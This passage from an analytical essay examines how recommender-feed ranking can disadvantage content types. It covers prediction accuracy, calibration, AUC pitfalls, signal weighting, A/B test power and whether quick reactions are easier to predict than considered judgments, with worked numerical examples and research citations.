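Rastogi and Joachims (2023), in *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty*, accept that this ranking is optimal in that sense but call it unfair. They imagine a college with 12,000 applicants and 500 places. The model has a lot of information about the 10,000 majority applicants, and gives 1,000 of them a 90% chance of being qualified and the other 9,000 a 1% chance. It has little information about the 2,000 minority applicants and gives each a 10% chance. If staff review applications in order of these predictions, they find 500 qualified applicants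 after about 556 reviews, all of them from the majority. They never review the 200 or so qualified minority applicants.

Rastogi and Joachims propose that the top of the ranking, at any cutoff, should contain the same fraction of each group's qualified candidates. Their method sorts each group separately and fills each position from whichever group keeps these fractions closest to equal. In the college example, the 500 places would go to about 416 of the 990 qualified majority applicants and 84 of the 200 qualified minority applicants, or 42% of each.

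That would take about 1,300 reviews instead of 556, because staff would have to read 840 minority applications to find the 84. The effect isn't always so large. In another of their examples, with 25 candidates and four places, the expected number of suitable candidates falls only from 3.3 to 3.0.

The argument for fairness is stronger for a college than for a feed. Applicants have a claim to be considered, and the college pays staff to read even the applications it will reject. In a feed, the user does the reviewing, and she could reasonably complain if she had to swipe past 756 lectures to find 84 she liked. Still, when the feed doesn't show lectures, the people who make them lose an audience, and some users miss lectures they would have loved.

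"Bias" is still a reasonable word for a difference in exposure between equally valuable types of content, but such a difference doesn't by itself justify giving lectures more places. In the table of four rankings, moving from the corrected estimates to equal shares lowers the average response from 1.19 to 1.08, while perfect knowledge would raise it to 1.80. Better information about lectures would help both their makers and the users, so it makes sense to look for that before setting a quota.

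### When a click doesn't record how much the user gained

The claim that calibrated rankings are optimal applies only to the response the platform measures. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) studies what happens when a click records that a user chose an item but not how much she gained from it. In its model, a user visits a platform repeatedly and each time picks the best of several recommended items or does something else. Most users prefer popular content, and a minority prefers niche content. At first the platform doesn't know who belongs to the minority, but it can learn this from users' choices.

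Their theoretical analysis and numerical results show that maximising engagement can greatly reduce users' utility, meaning how much they gain. A simpler example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 20% of users are fans of niche content. They enjoy popular items as much as other users do, but gain ten times as much from a niche item that appeals to them as from a popular one that does. Each popular item has a 50% chance of appealing to any user. Each niche item has a 50% chance of appealing to a fan and no chance with anyone else. The feed shows four items per visit, and the user clicks on the best one that appeals to her, if there is one.

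If the platform shows a user four popular items, the chance that at least one appeals to her is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. If it shows four niche items to a fan, the chance is also about 94%. A system that maximises clicks therefore shows popular items to everyone, because finding out who the fans are would not produce more clicks.

Now suppose the platform replaces one of the four popular items with a niche item on each user's first visit. The share of users who click falls from about 94% to 89% on that visit, because most users now have only three items that might appeal to them. But half the fans click the niche item, and from then on the platform can show them niche content. If each visit counts 90% as much as the one before (a discount factor of 0.9), total clicks fall by 0.5% and total utility rises by 90%.

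Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar propose a similar policy, which starts with a mix of popular and niche items and adapts to what users choose. As the platform gives more weight to the future, the policy comes close to the best possible engagement and utility. This finding comes from a model rather than a test on a live platform, so it doesn't show how much users of YouTube or TikTok would gain.

Several assumptions carry the result:

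- A click has to look the same whether the user gained a little or a lot. If the platform recorded the gain, even a system that looked only at its own records would want to find the fans.
- Niche fans have to be willing to click on popular content. If they ignored it, showing them niche items would bring extra clicks, and a patient system that maximised engagement would learn to do so.
- The feed has to show several items at once. With one item per visit, replacing a popular item with a niche one would cut the click rate in the example from 50% to 10%.
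- Users have to come back, because most of the gain comes after the platform has learned who the fans are.

The third assumption makes it unclear how far the result applies to a full-screen feed like TikTok's. The feed shows only one video at a time, but users can swipe past one they don't like in a second or two, so showing a niche video may hurt the platform far less than losing a visit would.

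The model also shows how the two biases can reinforce each other. At first, the platform can't predict who the niche fans are, which is a predictability problem. It could find them with little effort, but its records give it no reason to, because clicks don't measure how much users gained.

### Measuring accuracy for each type of content

To find out whether prediction accuracy is affecting a real feed, an assessor needs a sample of predictions the model made before it had data on the outcomes, along with those outcomes and the type of each item. The sample should include items shown at random, because otherwise it contains only items the system already ranked highly.

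The assessor checks calibration first because it determines which type of content a difference in accuracy will favour. For each type, the assessor sorts the predictions into ranges, such as 4–6%, and compares the average prediction in each range with how often the outcome occurred. The types have to be checked separately because a model can look well calibrated overall while its predictions are too high for one type and too low for another. The top ranges matter most because the items in them fill the feed. If the model gives some lectures a 20% chance of a like but only 8% of them get one, its predictions for lectures are too extreme, and lectures may be getting too many places in the feed.

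The next step is to calculate, for each content type, the standard deviation of the scores and the share of items that score high enough to reach the visible part of the feed. If lecture scores vary much less than cooking video scores, few lectures will reach it.

A narrow spread of predictions isn't necessarily a fault, though. Predictions with a standard deviation of 0.4 could come from a model that captures 16% of the variance between lectures that differ widely (σ = 1), or from one that captures all of the variance between lectures that differ little (σ = 0.4). In the second case, there are no outstanding lectures for the system to miss. R² distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0.16 in the first and 1 in the second.

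R² is easy to misread when the outcome is a single yes or no. Suppose users' true chances of liking a lecture average 5%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The variance of the true chances is 0.0009, but the variance of individual likes is 0.0475, because whether someone taps "like" is mostly luck. Even a perfect model would have an R² of 1.9% when tested against individual likes. If the assessor finds an R² of 1%, the model captures about half of the variance in the true chances.

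For each type, the assessor should therefore divide the measured R² by the highest value a perfect model could reach. For outcomes that can repeat, such as finishing an episode of a show, the covariance between two occasions estimates the real variance, provided the luck on each occasion is independent and the user's taste hasn't changed in between.

An outside assessor usually has to use a substitute for the platform's model. Rastogi and Joachims did this to test whether Amazon's search results favoured Amazon's own brands. They calibrated an existing model's predictions of how relevant a product is to a search, for both Amazon's brands and other brands, then compared what fraction of each group's relevant products appeared near the top. The results suggested that Amazon's brands might have an advantage. Rastogi and Joachims don't consider this conclusive, because Amazon's system may use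 information that the substitute lacked, such as star ratings and product descriptions. An outsider's estimate of R² would have the same problem, because it would describe the outsider's model and not the platform's.

### Why AUC can mislead

Engineers often report a model's accuracy as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case, such as an item the user liked, has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Calculating AUC separately for each type of content and comparing the results can be misleading when some types get far more likes than others.

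Suppose the model predicts a 15% chance of a like for half of the cooking videos and 5% for the other half. For lectures, it predicts 1.5% for half and 0.5% for the other half. If these predictions are calibrated, AUC is 0.64 for cooking videos and 0.63 for lectures, so the model seems about equally good at both. But the gap between the two scores is 10 percentage points for cooking videos and only 1 for lectures. If an item needs a predicted chance of at least 10% to be shown, half of the cooking videos are shown and none of the lectures are.

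*One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) explains the problem in terms of cut-offs. AUC is a kind of average over every possible cut-off, with more weight on cut-offs where a group has many scores. If two groups' scores are distributed differently, their AUCs weight the cut-offs differently. The paper proposes using the same weights for both groups, and describes putting all the weight on the cut-off in use as a natural choice. For a feed, the assessor would calculate the share of liked items above the cut-off minus the share of other items above it. In the example, this is 75% − 47%, or 28 percentage points, for cooking videos and zero for lectures.

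A feed can be heavily skewed even if AUC is perfect within every content type. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) shows this with a simple formula. The types are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each item's score is four times its type's number, plus one if the user likes it. Items of type 1 then score 4 or 5, and items of type 2 score 8 or 9. Within each type, every item the user likes ranks above every item they don't, so AUC is 1. But every item of type 2 ranks above every item of type 1, including the ones the user likes.

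To catch this, an assessor has to compare items across types as well. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on medical prediction, shows how to split overall AUC into comparisons within and between groups. In the example with two types, a type 1 item the user likes never outranks a type 2 item the user doesn't like, so this comparison has a value of 0 instead of 1.

### Scarce data or real unpredictability

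If the model does predict lectures poorly, the assessor still has to find out why. Lectures may be rare, so the model has few examples to learn from. Or people's reactions to them may depend on something the platform has no data on, in which case more examples of the same kind won't help.

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) give three reasons why a model may be less accurate for one group than another: it has too little data, its form suits one group better, or the available information predicts one group's outcomes less well. They prove that in the last case even the best possible model will have unequal errors, which can be equalised only by collecting new information or accepting predictions worse than that model's.

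To tell whether more data would help, Chen and colleagues use learning curves, which show how a model's error for each group changes with the amount of training data. They assume that error eventually follows

Error = αn^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of examples, α and β determine how fast the error falls, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. An assessor can estimate the curve by training the same model on random parts of the existing data.

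Suppose the model has an R² of 0.16 for both lectures and poems. When engineers train it on a quarter of the data, R² falls to 0.08 for lectures but only to 0.155 for poems. If the error that more data can remove halves each time the data quadruples, R² will approach 0.24 for lectures as the data grows, but will stay below 0.17 for poems. The platform could therefore improve its predictions for lectures by showing more of them to more people, but for poems it would need new kinds of information about the poems or its users.

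These forecasts are rough. Chen and colleagues warn that δ is hard to estimate from limited data, because the part of the error that is still falling tends to dominate the curve. More fundamentally, *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) notes that the error no model could remove is defined by comparison with the best possible model, which nobody has in practice. The figures can also change whenever the platform retrains its model, because a content type that gets few places in the ranking produces few new examples.

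A flat learning curve shows only that more of the same data won't help. To find what might, Chen and colleagues suggest looking for clusters of cases where the gap in error between groups is largest, and asking what could distinguish the cases in each cluster. For the bookkeeping lecture, an assessor might find that the model does worst among users who watch history videos, because some of them love the lecture and others leave at once. If those who love it turn out to be accountants, asking users one question about their jobs could improve the predictions more than collecting another million views.

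## How signals are weighted and how success is tested

Even with good predictions of clicks, likes and survey answers, someone has to decide how much each prediction counts towards a post's rank. According to Milli and colleagues, employees usually choose these weights by hand, relying on A/B tests, user surveys and their own judgement.

Platforms can't test every combination of weights. X lists 15 predicted actions in its documentation, and trying just three possible weights for each would take 3¹⁵, or more than 14 million, versions of the feed. Many platforms would like to know which weights maximise long-term retention, but the industry workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues found no agreed way to estimate them. Experiments have to be large and long, so a platform can only run a few. Existing records give more precise estimates, but those estimates can be wrong. If people who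 comment a lot also come back a lot, commenting may bring them back, or the people who comment may already be the keenest users.

In practice, platforms rely on rules of thumb. Workshop participants generally thought that active engagement improves retention more than passive engagement, so a long comment should count more than a short one, and a bookmark more than a glance. This view comes mostly from experience inside firms. The only public evidence Cunningham and colleagues give for it is YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time.

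Weights set by rule of thumb can have harmful effects. When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each one, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. Milli and colleagues cite leaked documents in which Facebook's own researchers linked the high weight on anger to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content. By 2021 Facebook had removed the weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts.

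### Value against noise

Milli and colleagues try to replace guesswork with a formula. In their model, two producers compete for one user's attention, and one producer's item is worth more to her than the other's. The model's prediction that she will perform some behaviour on an item has four parts:

Prediction = value + bias + noise + effort

Value is how much the user would value the item on reflection. Bias covers the user's other reasons for the behaviour, such as a lurid thumbnail that prompts a click. Noise is the error that comes from training on limited data. Effort is whatever the producer does to encourage the behaviour, such as begging for likes.

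A behaviour's value-faithfulness is the average difference between its predicted probability for the better item and for the worse one, leaving aside producers' effort. For example, if a user would click "like" on the better item 30% of the time and on the worse one 10% of the time, a like has a value-faithfulness of 0.2. Effort does not affect the user's ideal weights, because both producers have the same incentives and make the same effort, so the effects cancel out.

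The platform wants the better item to rank first as often as possible. If the noise follows a bell curve and is independent across behaviours, then

Chance that the better item ranks first = Φ(Σ wⱼVFⱼ ÷ √(2 Σ wⱼ²σⱼ²))

where wⱼ is the weight on behaviour j, VFⱼ is its value-faithfulness, σⱼ² is the variance of its noise, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The top of the fraction is the better item's average lead. The bottom is the typical error in that lead, with a 2 because both items' predictions contain noise.

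Raising a weight increases the lead in proportion to VFⱼ, but it also increases the variance of the error, in proportion to wⱼσⱼ². At the best weights, the trade-off between the two is the same for every behaviour, which gives

w* ∝ Σ⁻¹VF, or for each behaviour, wⱼ* ∝ VFⱼ ÷ σⱼ²

Here Σ is a table with the noise variances on its diagonal, and ∝ means "in proportion to".

Suppose a like has a value-faithfulness of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01, while a survey answer has 0.6 and 0.09. Dividing faithfulness by variance gives 20 for the like and 6.67 for the survey answer, so their normalised weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The survey answer gets a third of the like's weight despite being three times as faithful, because its variance is nine times as high.

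| Weight on like | Weight on survey | Chance that the better item ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 92.1% |
| 0 | 1 | 92.1% |
| 0.25 (by faithfulness alone) | 0.75 | 94.1% |
| 0.75 (by the formula) | 0.25 | 97.7% |

A signal's influence on ranking depends on both its weight and how much its predictions differ between items. The like has a weight of 0.75 and its predictions differ by 0.2, so it adds 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 to the better item's lead. The survey has a weight of only 0.25, but its predictions differ by 0.6, so it also adds 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. An assessor who finds a low weight on surveys therefore has to check how widely the predictions vary before concluding that the platform ignores surveys.

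The example also suggests that measuring a faithful signal more precisely justifies giving it more weight. If the platform collected enough extra answers to halve the survey's variance, the survey's best weight would rise from 0.25 to 0.4, and the better item would rank first 99.3% of the time. Raising the weight without collecting more answers would make the ranking worse.

Rare signals can still improve a ranking. Cunningham and colleagues describe a 2022 Facebook analysis which found that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Facebook nonetheless built a model to predict how likely a user was to dislike a post, using signals such as clicks on the "x" that hides it. Adding this prediction to the ranking raised "worth your time" survey results by 3.3% and cut "viral inflammatory content" by 8–10%.

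The formula assumes raw estimates, but many models already pull uncertain predictions towards the average, as the corrected estimates for lectures did. With such models, dividing by the variance as well would penalise the survey twice.

### The test on Facebook reactions

Milli and colleagues tried the formula on a dataset of about 70 million web addresses that people had shared publicly on Facebook. For each address, Facebook provided counts of views and reactions by age, gender and political leaning, with random noise added to protect privacy. The researchers used six reactions: like, love, haha, wow, sorry and anger.

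They had no survey of what people valued, so they counted each "love" reaction as one unit of value and weighted every other reaction by its correlation with love. If wows had a correlation of 0.4, for example, 100 wows would add 40 units to an address's total value.

They then compared three sets of weights. The first used the formula, with both faithfulness and noise, the second used faithfulness alone, and the third was Facebook's own, which gave a like a weight of 1 and every other reaction a weight of 5. They estimated the first two sets on one month of data from 2017 and ranked the next month's addresses, keeping only those with at least 100,000 views.

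The formula's weights produced more total value than either alternative. They also surfaced less misinformation, according to Facebook's outside fact-checkers, and better-quality websites, according to a score that combines several expert ratings. The researchers had defined value so that faithfulness alone would have been the best guide to it if the predictions had contained no noise.

Here, accounting for how well each reaction could be predicted brought the ranking closer to the chosen measure of value, and two outcomes that were not in the formula improved as well. This counts against the idea that favouring predictable signals always harms users. Lerman, by contrast, expects a system that favours what it can predict to drift away from what people want.

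The less noisy signal was the rarer one. Weighting by faithfulness alone put the most weight on loves and likes, while the formula, which also accounts for predictability, put the most on loves and wows. This is likely because common reactions have larger errors in absolute terms. With the same number of views, the variance in an estimated like rate of 2% is about twenty times the variance in an estimated wow rate of 0.1%. Favouring predictable signals therefore doesn't always mean favouring the most common reaction.

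But the result has limits. Nobody saw these rankings, and every user would have got the same list. More importantly for observability bias, the test could not detect value that left no reaction. If 10,000 people read the pensions essay, changed their minds and tapped nothing, they would add nothing to its value as the test defined it. A report on a famine might also score badly. If "sorry" had almost no correlation with "love", 10,000 grateful readers who tapped "sorry" would add almost nothing to the report's value.

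### One set of weights for every kind of content

Even with a better measure of value, the formula could widen the gap between types of content, because it uses the same value-faithfulness figure for a given behaviour across all of them. Suppose people who value a video tend to tap "like" and to praise it in a survey, as in the example above. Suppose also that people who value an essay praise it just as much but are no more likely to tap "like" than people who don't value it.

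Being valued adds 0.30 to a video's score under the formula's weights, but only 0.15 to an essay's. With weights based on faithfulness alone, it adds 0.50 for the video and 0.45 for the essay. The noise correction improves the ranking of videos but cuts the essay's gain from 90% of the video's to 50%.

The platform could estimate value-faithfulness separately for essays and videos, and convert both scores into the same units of value. Meta says the influence of each prediction on Facebook's feed already varies with the person and the content. It gives the example of people who never use the "like" button, for whom time spent reading may be a better sign of value. This is the right kind of adjustment for the essay, but Meta doesn't say how large it is.

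### What a launch test can detect

A change in the weights usually has to pass an A/B test of one or two weeks before it reaches everyone. The smaller the difference between the two groups, the more people the test needs to distinguish that difference from chance.

Statisticians often measure an effect by d, the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. With n answers in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(2/n) in the same units. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives roughly

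n ≈ 16 ÷ d² answers per group

Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations takes 6,400 answers in each group, and detecting one of 0.005 takes 640,000. If only 1% of people reply to a survey, the platform has to ask 64 million people per group to get 640,000 answers. For a metric the platform logs for everyone, such as clicks, 640,000 people per group are enough.

This makes a launch test another source of observability bias. Suppose a test has a million people in each group, and a change that helps essays raises survey answers by 0.02 standard deviations but lowers clicks by 0.005. With 10,000 survey answers per group, the test has a 29% chance of detecting the gain. It has a 94% chance of detecting the loss of clicks, although that effect is a quarter as large. A manager who follows the significant results will usually reject the change.

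Effects in this range are realistic. Cunningham and colleagues report that even large changes to ranking have typically moved broad outcomes, such as well-being or polarisation, by less than 0.05 standard deviations over six weeks. Facebook employees complained that measures of how people felt about the company were often too noisy to guide everyday decisions. Workshop participants thought only the largest platforms could expect to detect changes in users' overall satisfaction.

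In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its change to "meaningful social interactions" and found no effect on general well-being compared with a group that had gone six months without the change. If the groups were the same size, the survey could reliably have detected an effect of about 0.018 standard deviations or more. The result is therefore good evidence against a large average effect within the experiment, but it provides little evidence about effects on publishers, or on people in both groups who read the same publishers.

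Averages can also hide effects on the users who matter most for these two biases. Suppose a tenth of users love lectures, and a change raises their satisfaction by 0.05 standard deviations without affecting anyone else. The average effect across all users is 0.005 standard deviations, and detecting it would take 640,000 survey answers per group. If the platform had identified the lecture lovers beforehand and surveyed only them, 6,400 answers per group would be enough.

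A platform can also test many changes together. If twenty changes each raise satisfaction by 0.005 standard deviations and their effects add up, a group that gets none of them will end up 0.1 standard deviations behind. The platform could detect that difference with 1,600 answers per group, though it wouldn't learn which changes had helped. Long-running holdback groups already allow this comparison, so the main extra work is asking the survey questions.

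### When two weeks give the wrong answer

Adding more users to a test does not correct for ending it too soon. Facebook's experiment with fewer checks on clickbait raised activity at first but lowered it over two years. After a month, people were seeing about 0.4% more posts, and a larger sample would only have made Facebook more confident that the checks were reducing activity.

A short test of YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos would have led to the opposite mistake, because watch time dipped before it recovered. One plausible explanation for both cases is that people keep clicking on disappointing content for a while before they learn to expect it and visit less. In Cunningham and colleagues' account, neither experiment tested this directly.

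The evidence is also second-hand. The Facebook results come from leaked documents and a journalist's book, and the YouTube result comes from Cristos Goodrow of YouTube, quoted in another book. Both measure activity, so they show that short tests can mislead a firm about whether a change serves its own goals, but not whether users valued the feed more. Two striking cases are also too few to estimate how often a result reverses.

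An effect can change in size over time without reversing. In a 2018 experiment, Facebook gave some users a largely chronological feed, and after 10 days they were spending 3% less time on the platform. The gap was still growing when the test ended. In a similar experiment in 2020, the average drop over three months was 20%. The feeds weren't identical, so the length of the test may not explain the whole difference, but a 10-day test would probably have missed most of the effect.

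An assessor can ask how the platform decides that a test has run long enough, and request a list of past changes with both the two-week result and the result from a long-running holdback. If short tests have repeatedly undervalued changes that help one type of content, the launch process is itself biased, regardless of the weights.

### Rewarding the task that can be measured

Economists have a general theory of this problem. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, which Milli and colleagues cite among related work, considers a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. A bonus for the measurable tasks makes her work harder on them, but she may take the time from the others, so the employer can be better off paying a flat wage.

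Schools are the usual example. Suppose a teacher has 40 hours a week to divide between arithmetic, which the school tests, and curiosity, which it can't test. Pupils gain 10√*a* from *a* hours of arithmetic and 10√*b* from *b* hours of curiosity. On a flat salary she has no reason to prefer either task, so she splits the time equally, as the school asks, and pupils gain about 89 in total.

Now the school pays a bonus for test scores. She spends all 40 hours on arithmetic, and the gain falls to 63. Even if the bonus persuades her to work 50 hours, pupils gain only 71. She would have to work 80 hours to match the original gain. The bonus does harm even if the test measures arithmetic perfectly.

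An engineering team whose targets depend on clicks has an incentive to spend a month improving click predictions rather than finding out whether people learned anything from essays, because only the better predictions will show up in a launch test. Content creators face similar incentives.

In Milli and colleagues' formula, a behaviour's weight depends on its faithfulness and noise relative to those of the other recorded behaviours. Holmström and Milgrom show that the right reward for a measured task also depends on what the employer can't measure, a factor the formula leaves out. If weighting likes takes places in the ranking from essays whose value goes unrecorded, a platform should give likes less weight than their accuracy alone would justify.

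Their remedy needs adapting, however. An employer can halve a bonus, but if a platform halves every weight in a pure ranking formula, the order stays the same. The platform would have to weaken the influence of engagement in another way, such as adding a separate term for content whose value it records poorly, or reserving some places for that content. The theory also gives no reason to do this if pursuing one goal also advances the other. For example, if the posts that people like are also the ones that teach them something, rewarding likes will help with both. The platform has to check whether this is true for each type of content.

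### What platforms have published

Twitter was the first major platform to publish its formula for combining engagement predictions, according to Arvind Narayanan's analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Twitter keeps the weights separate from the code because it adjusts them often, and it had already updated the published file once by the time Narayanan wrote about it.

Later releases were less informative. The 2025 code has places for 30 weights, but Bekavac and Mayer found that all default to 0.0. The live system fills in the real values when it runs, and these can differ between experimental groups. X released a new system in January 2026 (on the 20th, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*). Its documentation gives the formula without any numbers. The May 2026 update added a small pre-trained model that outsiders can run, but it doesn't show what the live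 system predicts.

X seems to have published weights again since then. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, report that a set released in August 2026 lowered the weight on a reply from 13.5 to 5.0. This doesn't prove that replies have lost influence, because a weight matters only relative to the others.

| Platform and date | What is public | Numerical weights |
|---|---|---|
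| Twitter, 2023 | The formula and its main weights | Like 0.5, retweet 1, reply 13.5, reply that the author engages with 75 |
| X, 2025 | Code with 15 predictions in its default model | None (30 defaults of 0.0) |
| X, January and May 2026 | Formula and 15 predicted actions | None |
| X, August 2026 | Ranking weights, as reported by Li and Gao | Reply 5.0, among others |
| Facebook, undated | Descriptions of its most-used prediction models, out of more than 100 | None |
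| TikTok, leaked in 2021 | Formula with likes, comments, playtime and plays | None in the formula as Milli and colleagues quote it |

Meta groups its Facebook models by how well they indicate value, and says it tends to use the top group most. The prediction of whether a user will find a post "worth your time" appears to be in the second group, while predictions of clicks, shares and viewing time are in the first. This suggests that the survey has less influence than ordinary engagement, but without numbers it's impossible to tell how much less.

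The list of signals can be informative even without the weights. Narayanan noticed that Twitter's 2023 formula didn't seem to use "dwell", meaning whether a user pauses on a post. He approved, because people can't help staring at trashy posts they would never share. X's 2026 documentation includes a prediction of dwell. This may help the pensions essay, because the system can now use a signal from people who read it without responding, but it may help trashy posts just as much. Recording more outcomes reduces observability bias only if the new signal reflects the value of the content in question reasonably well.

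Li and Gao question whether any set of weights can be good enough. With the 2023 weights, a 27% chance of a like adds 0.135 to a post's score, as much as a 1% chance of a reply. A post that nobody will reply to can therefore reach the top on likes alone. Li and Gao rebuilt Twitter's ranking in a simulation based on posts about the 2024 US election, and labelled posts by the credibility of the websites they linked to. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of engagement with low-credibility posts and 46% with high-credibility ones.

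In the simulation, changing the weights did little to reduce the exposure advantage of low-credibility posts, and sometimes increased it. A "gate" worked better. It lowers a post's score when the system predicts too few replies and quotes, so that likes can't fully make up for a lack of them. Li and Gao report that the gate moved exposure away from low-credibility posts without reducing engagement.

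This seems to conflict with the Facebook study, in which better weights did reduce misinformation. But the studies used different platforms and signals, and neither tested its ranking on real users. The gate also depends on the assumption that replies are thoughtful, which is hard to accept for a post that starts a hostile argument. And it would not help the pensions essay, since a reader who changes her mind and scrolls on doesn't reply either.

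An assessor with access to the platform's data can test a weight's importance directly. The simplest test is to set the weight to zero for a sample of past requests, score all the candidates again and count how many places each type of content gains or loses. This measures the immediate effect on exposure, before users and creators respond. The assessor needs the weights used for each request, because users in different experiments may have had different weights at the same moment.

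## Whether quick reactions are easier to predict than considered judgments

The calculations so far don't determine which kind of content ranks lower as a result. If a platform recorded and predicted considered judgments better than gut reactions, essays could crowd out clickbait. Lerman expects the opposite because she thinks quick, emotional reactions are easier to predict. If she is right, a ranking system will tend to favour outrage, envy and lurid headlines even if nobody at the company wants it to.

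In her paper, she claims that quick reactions are more frequent than considered judgments, more alike across users, and easier to predict. She cites Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* for the first two claims and, for the third, a study of question-and-answer sites that she co-wrote.

Quick reactions are probably more frequent than considered judgments, since a user may swipe past hundreds of videos in an evening and think hard about only two. But frequent reactions aren't necessarily predictable, because a user may tap often and at random. The platform also decides how often it records each kind of response. Cunningham and colleagues note that item-level surveys reach only a small fraction of users and posts, so survey answers would be rare even if people formed a considered view of everything they saw.

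If quick reactions are more similar across users than considered judgments, they would be easier to predict for new users. Suppose that, leaving out random variation, the headline accounts for 70% of the variation in whether people tap on an article, and the reader's own taste accounts for 30%. Suppose also that the headline accounts for only 20% of the variation in whether people judge the article worth reading, and taste accounts for 80%. A model that has no information about the reader can then reach an R² of 0.7 for taps but only 0.2 for the judgment. The gap could close with enough history on each reader.

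Quick reactions may not be so alike from person to person, either. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan point out in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that some people find a bowl of nuts hard to resist and others don't.

### Five years of votes on Stack Exchange

The third claim is based on *The myopia of crowds* (Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues, 2017), a study of 250 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Users vote answers up or down, and the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. The data ran from August 2009 to September 2014 and included about 35 million votes.

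The researchers described each answer by a dozen attributes, such as its place on the page, its share of all the words in the answers, and its author's reputation. They fitted a separate model for each number of answers on a page, from two to twenty, using choices made before 2014, and used these models to predict choices made in 2014. Place on the page and share of the words had the strongest association with people's choices. Reputation, readability and links hardly mattered.

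Burghardt and colleagues found that people's choices became more predictable as the number of answers grew, with AUC rising to around 0.9. But they didn't compare quick reactions with considered ones, and had no record of how long anyone spent thinking. They inferred from the pattern that people were using mental shortcuts, and called this "consistent with, but not proof of" limited attention. They also acknowledged that people who vote when a question already has many answers may simply be lazier.

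The length of the list alone could explain some of the rise in AUC. Suppose people choose the top answer 70% of the time, whatever the length of the list, and otherwise pick one of the others at random. A model that uses only the order of the answers then has an AUC of 0.70 with two answers and 0.83 with ten. With two answers, a rejected answer has a 30% chance of being the top one, and with ten it has only a 3% chance, so the model gives a high score to a smaller share of rejected answers.

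A more serious problem is that these choices were mostly predictable from position. On pages with many answers, a model that used only page order did about as well as the full model. In a feed, the ranking system decides the order, and knowing that people tap whatever comes first doesn't help it decide what to put first. Predictability bias requires a model that can tell posts apart before placing them. People's habit of choosing the top item makes this harder to learn, because the labels partly reflect the order in which posts were previously shown.

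In the study's one comparison between two signals, the model was better at predicting which answer the asker would accept than at predicting other users' votes before acceptance. Burghardt and colleagues suggest that askers may rely more on shortcuts, since voters need some standing on the site, or that askers may just want whatever solves their problem. In the second case, acceptance could be the more considered response, because the asker may have tried the answer. Acceptance is also rarer, since each question can have at most one accepted answer. The comparison therefore gives the premise little support.

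### How much an answer's position matters

Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2018), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, tried to separate the effect of an answer's position from its quality, using a change in Stack Exchange's rules. Until August 2009, answers with equal scores appeared oldest first, and after that in random order.

On Stack Overflow, the network's largest site, the older of two tied answers was up to 30% more likely to get a vote when it was listed first than when the order was random. On pages with 15 answers, its chance of beating the other tied answer was about 45% when it was listed first and 35% in random order. Random order puts it ahead half the time, so its chance when listed second must have been about 25%, which means that moving it ahead of the other answer nearly doubled its chance.

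The researchers also paid 498 people to pick the best of two or eight randomly ordered answers to questions about English. Some participants saw invented scores beside the answers, with the highest score first. With eight answers, people favoured those near the top, more strongly if they saw scores. With two answers and no scores, they favoured the second.

Even so, once the researchers averaged over position, the same answers tended to be popular with both groups. The correlation was 0.67 for pages with two answers and 0.80 for pages with eight. People seem to have agreed somewhat about which answers were good, so quick reactions aren't the only ones users share.

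This study measured the effect of position, not how accurately a model could predict anyone's choice. The 30% figure is good evidence that votes are a flawed guide to quality, but not that quick reactions are easier to predict.

### Rushed and unhurried choices

A better test would put some people under time pressure and compare their choices with those of people who had time to think. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, did this to study prejudice. They asked 981 people to choose four films from a list of recommendations, each with a randomly assigned name that suggested the recommender's race and gender. In half of the conditions, people were rushed, with five minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds, while in the other half they had 15 minutes and were told this was plenty.

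Rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the person recommending it seemed to belong to their own group, compared with 1.4 points for unhurried participants. An algorithm trained on the rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places above the others on average, while one trained on the unhurried choices ranked them about one place above.

In a second experiment, 753 white men showed no statistically significant favouritism in either condition. Algorithms trained on their choices still favoured the men's own group, by 3.3 places with rushed data and 1.9 with unhurried data. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages out the unpredictable parts of a choice, so a small predictable influence makes up a larger share of what remains.

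An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose people click on own-group posts 1 percentage point more often than on out-group posts. Click rates also vary between posts for reasons the model can detect, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and for reasons it can't, with a standard deviation of 5 points. An own-group post would rank above an out-group post about 56% of the time if the system ranked posts by their true click rates, and 76% of the time if it ranked them by predicted click rates.

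This supports a weaker version of Lerman's claim. Whatever part of a reaction the model can predict will influence the ranking more than it influenced people's behaviour. But the same would be true of a predictable considered judgment.

Agan and colleagues compared the two algorithms' bias, which is different from their accuracy. Haste could make choices easier to predict if people fall back on simple cues, or harder if they pick almost at random. One participant complained that the timer left no time to read any of the recommendations. Data from a study like this could help settle the question if researchers trained one model on rushed choices and another on an equal number of unhurried ones, then tested each on new choices of the same kind.

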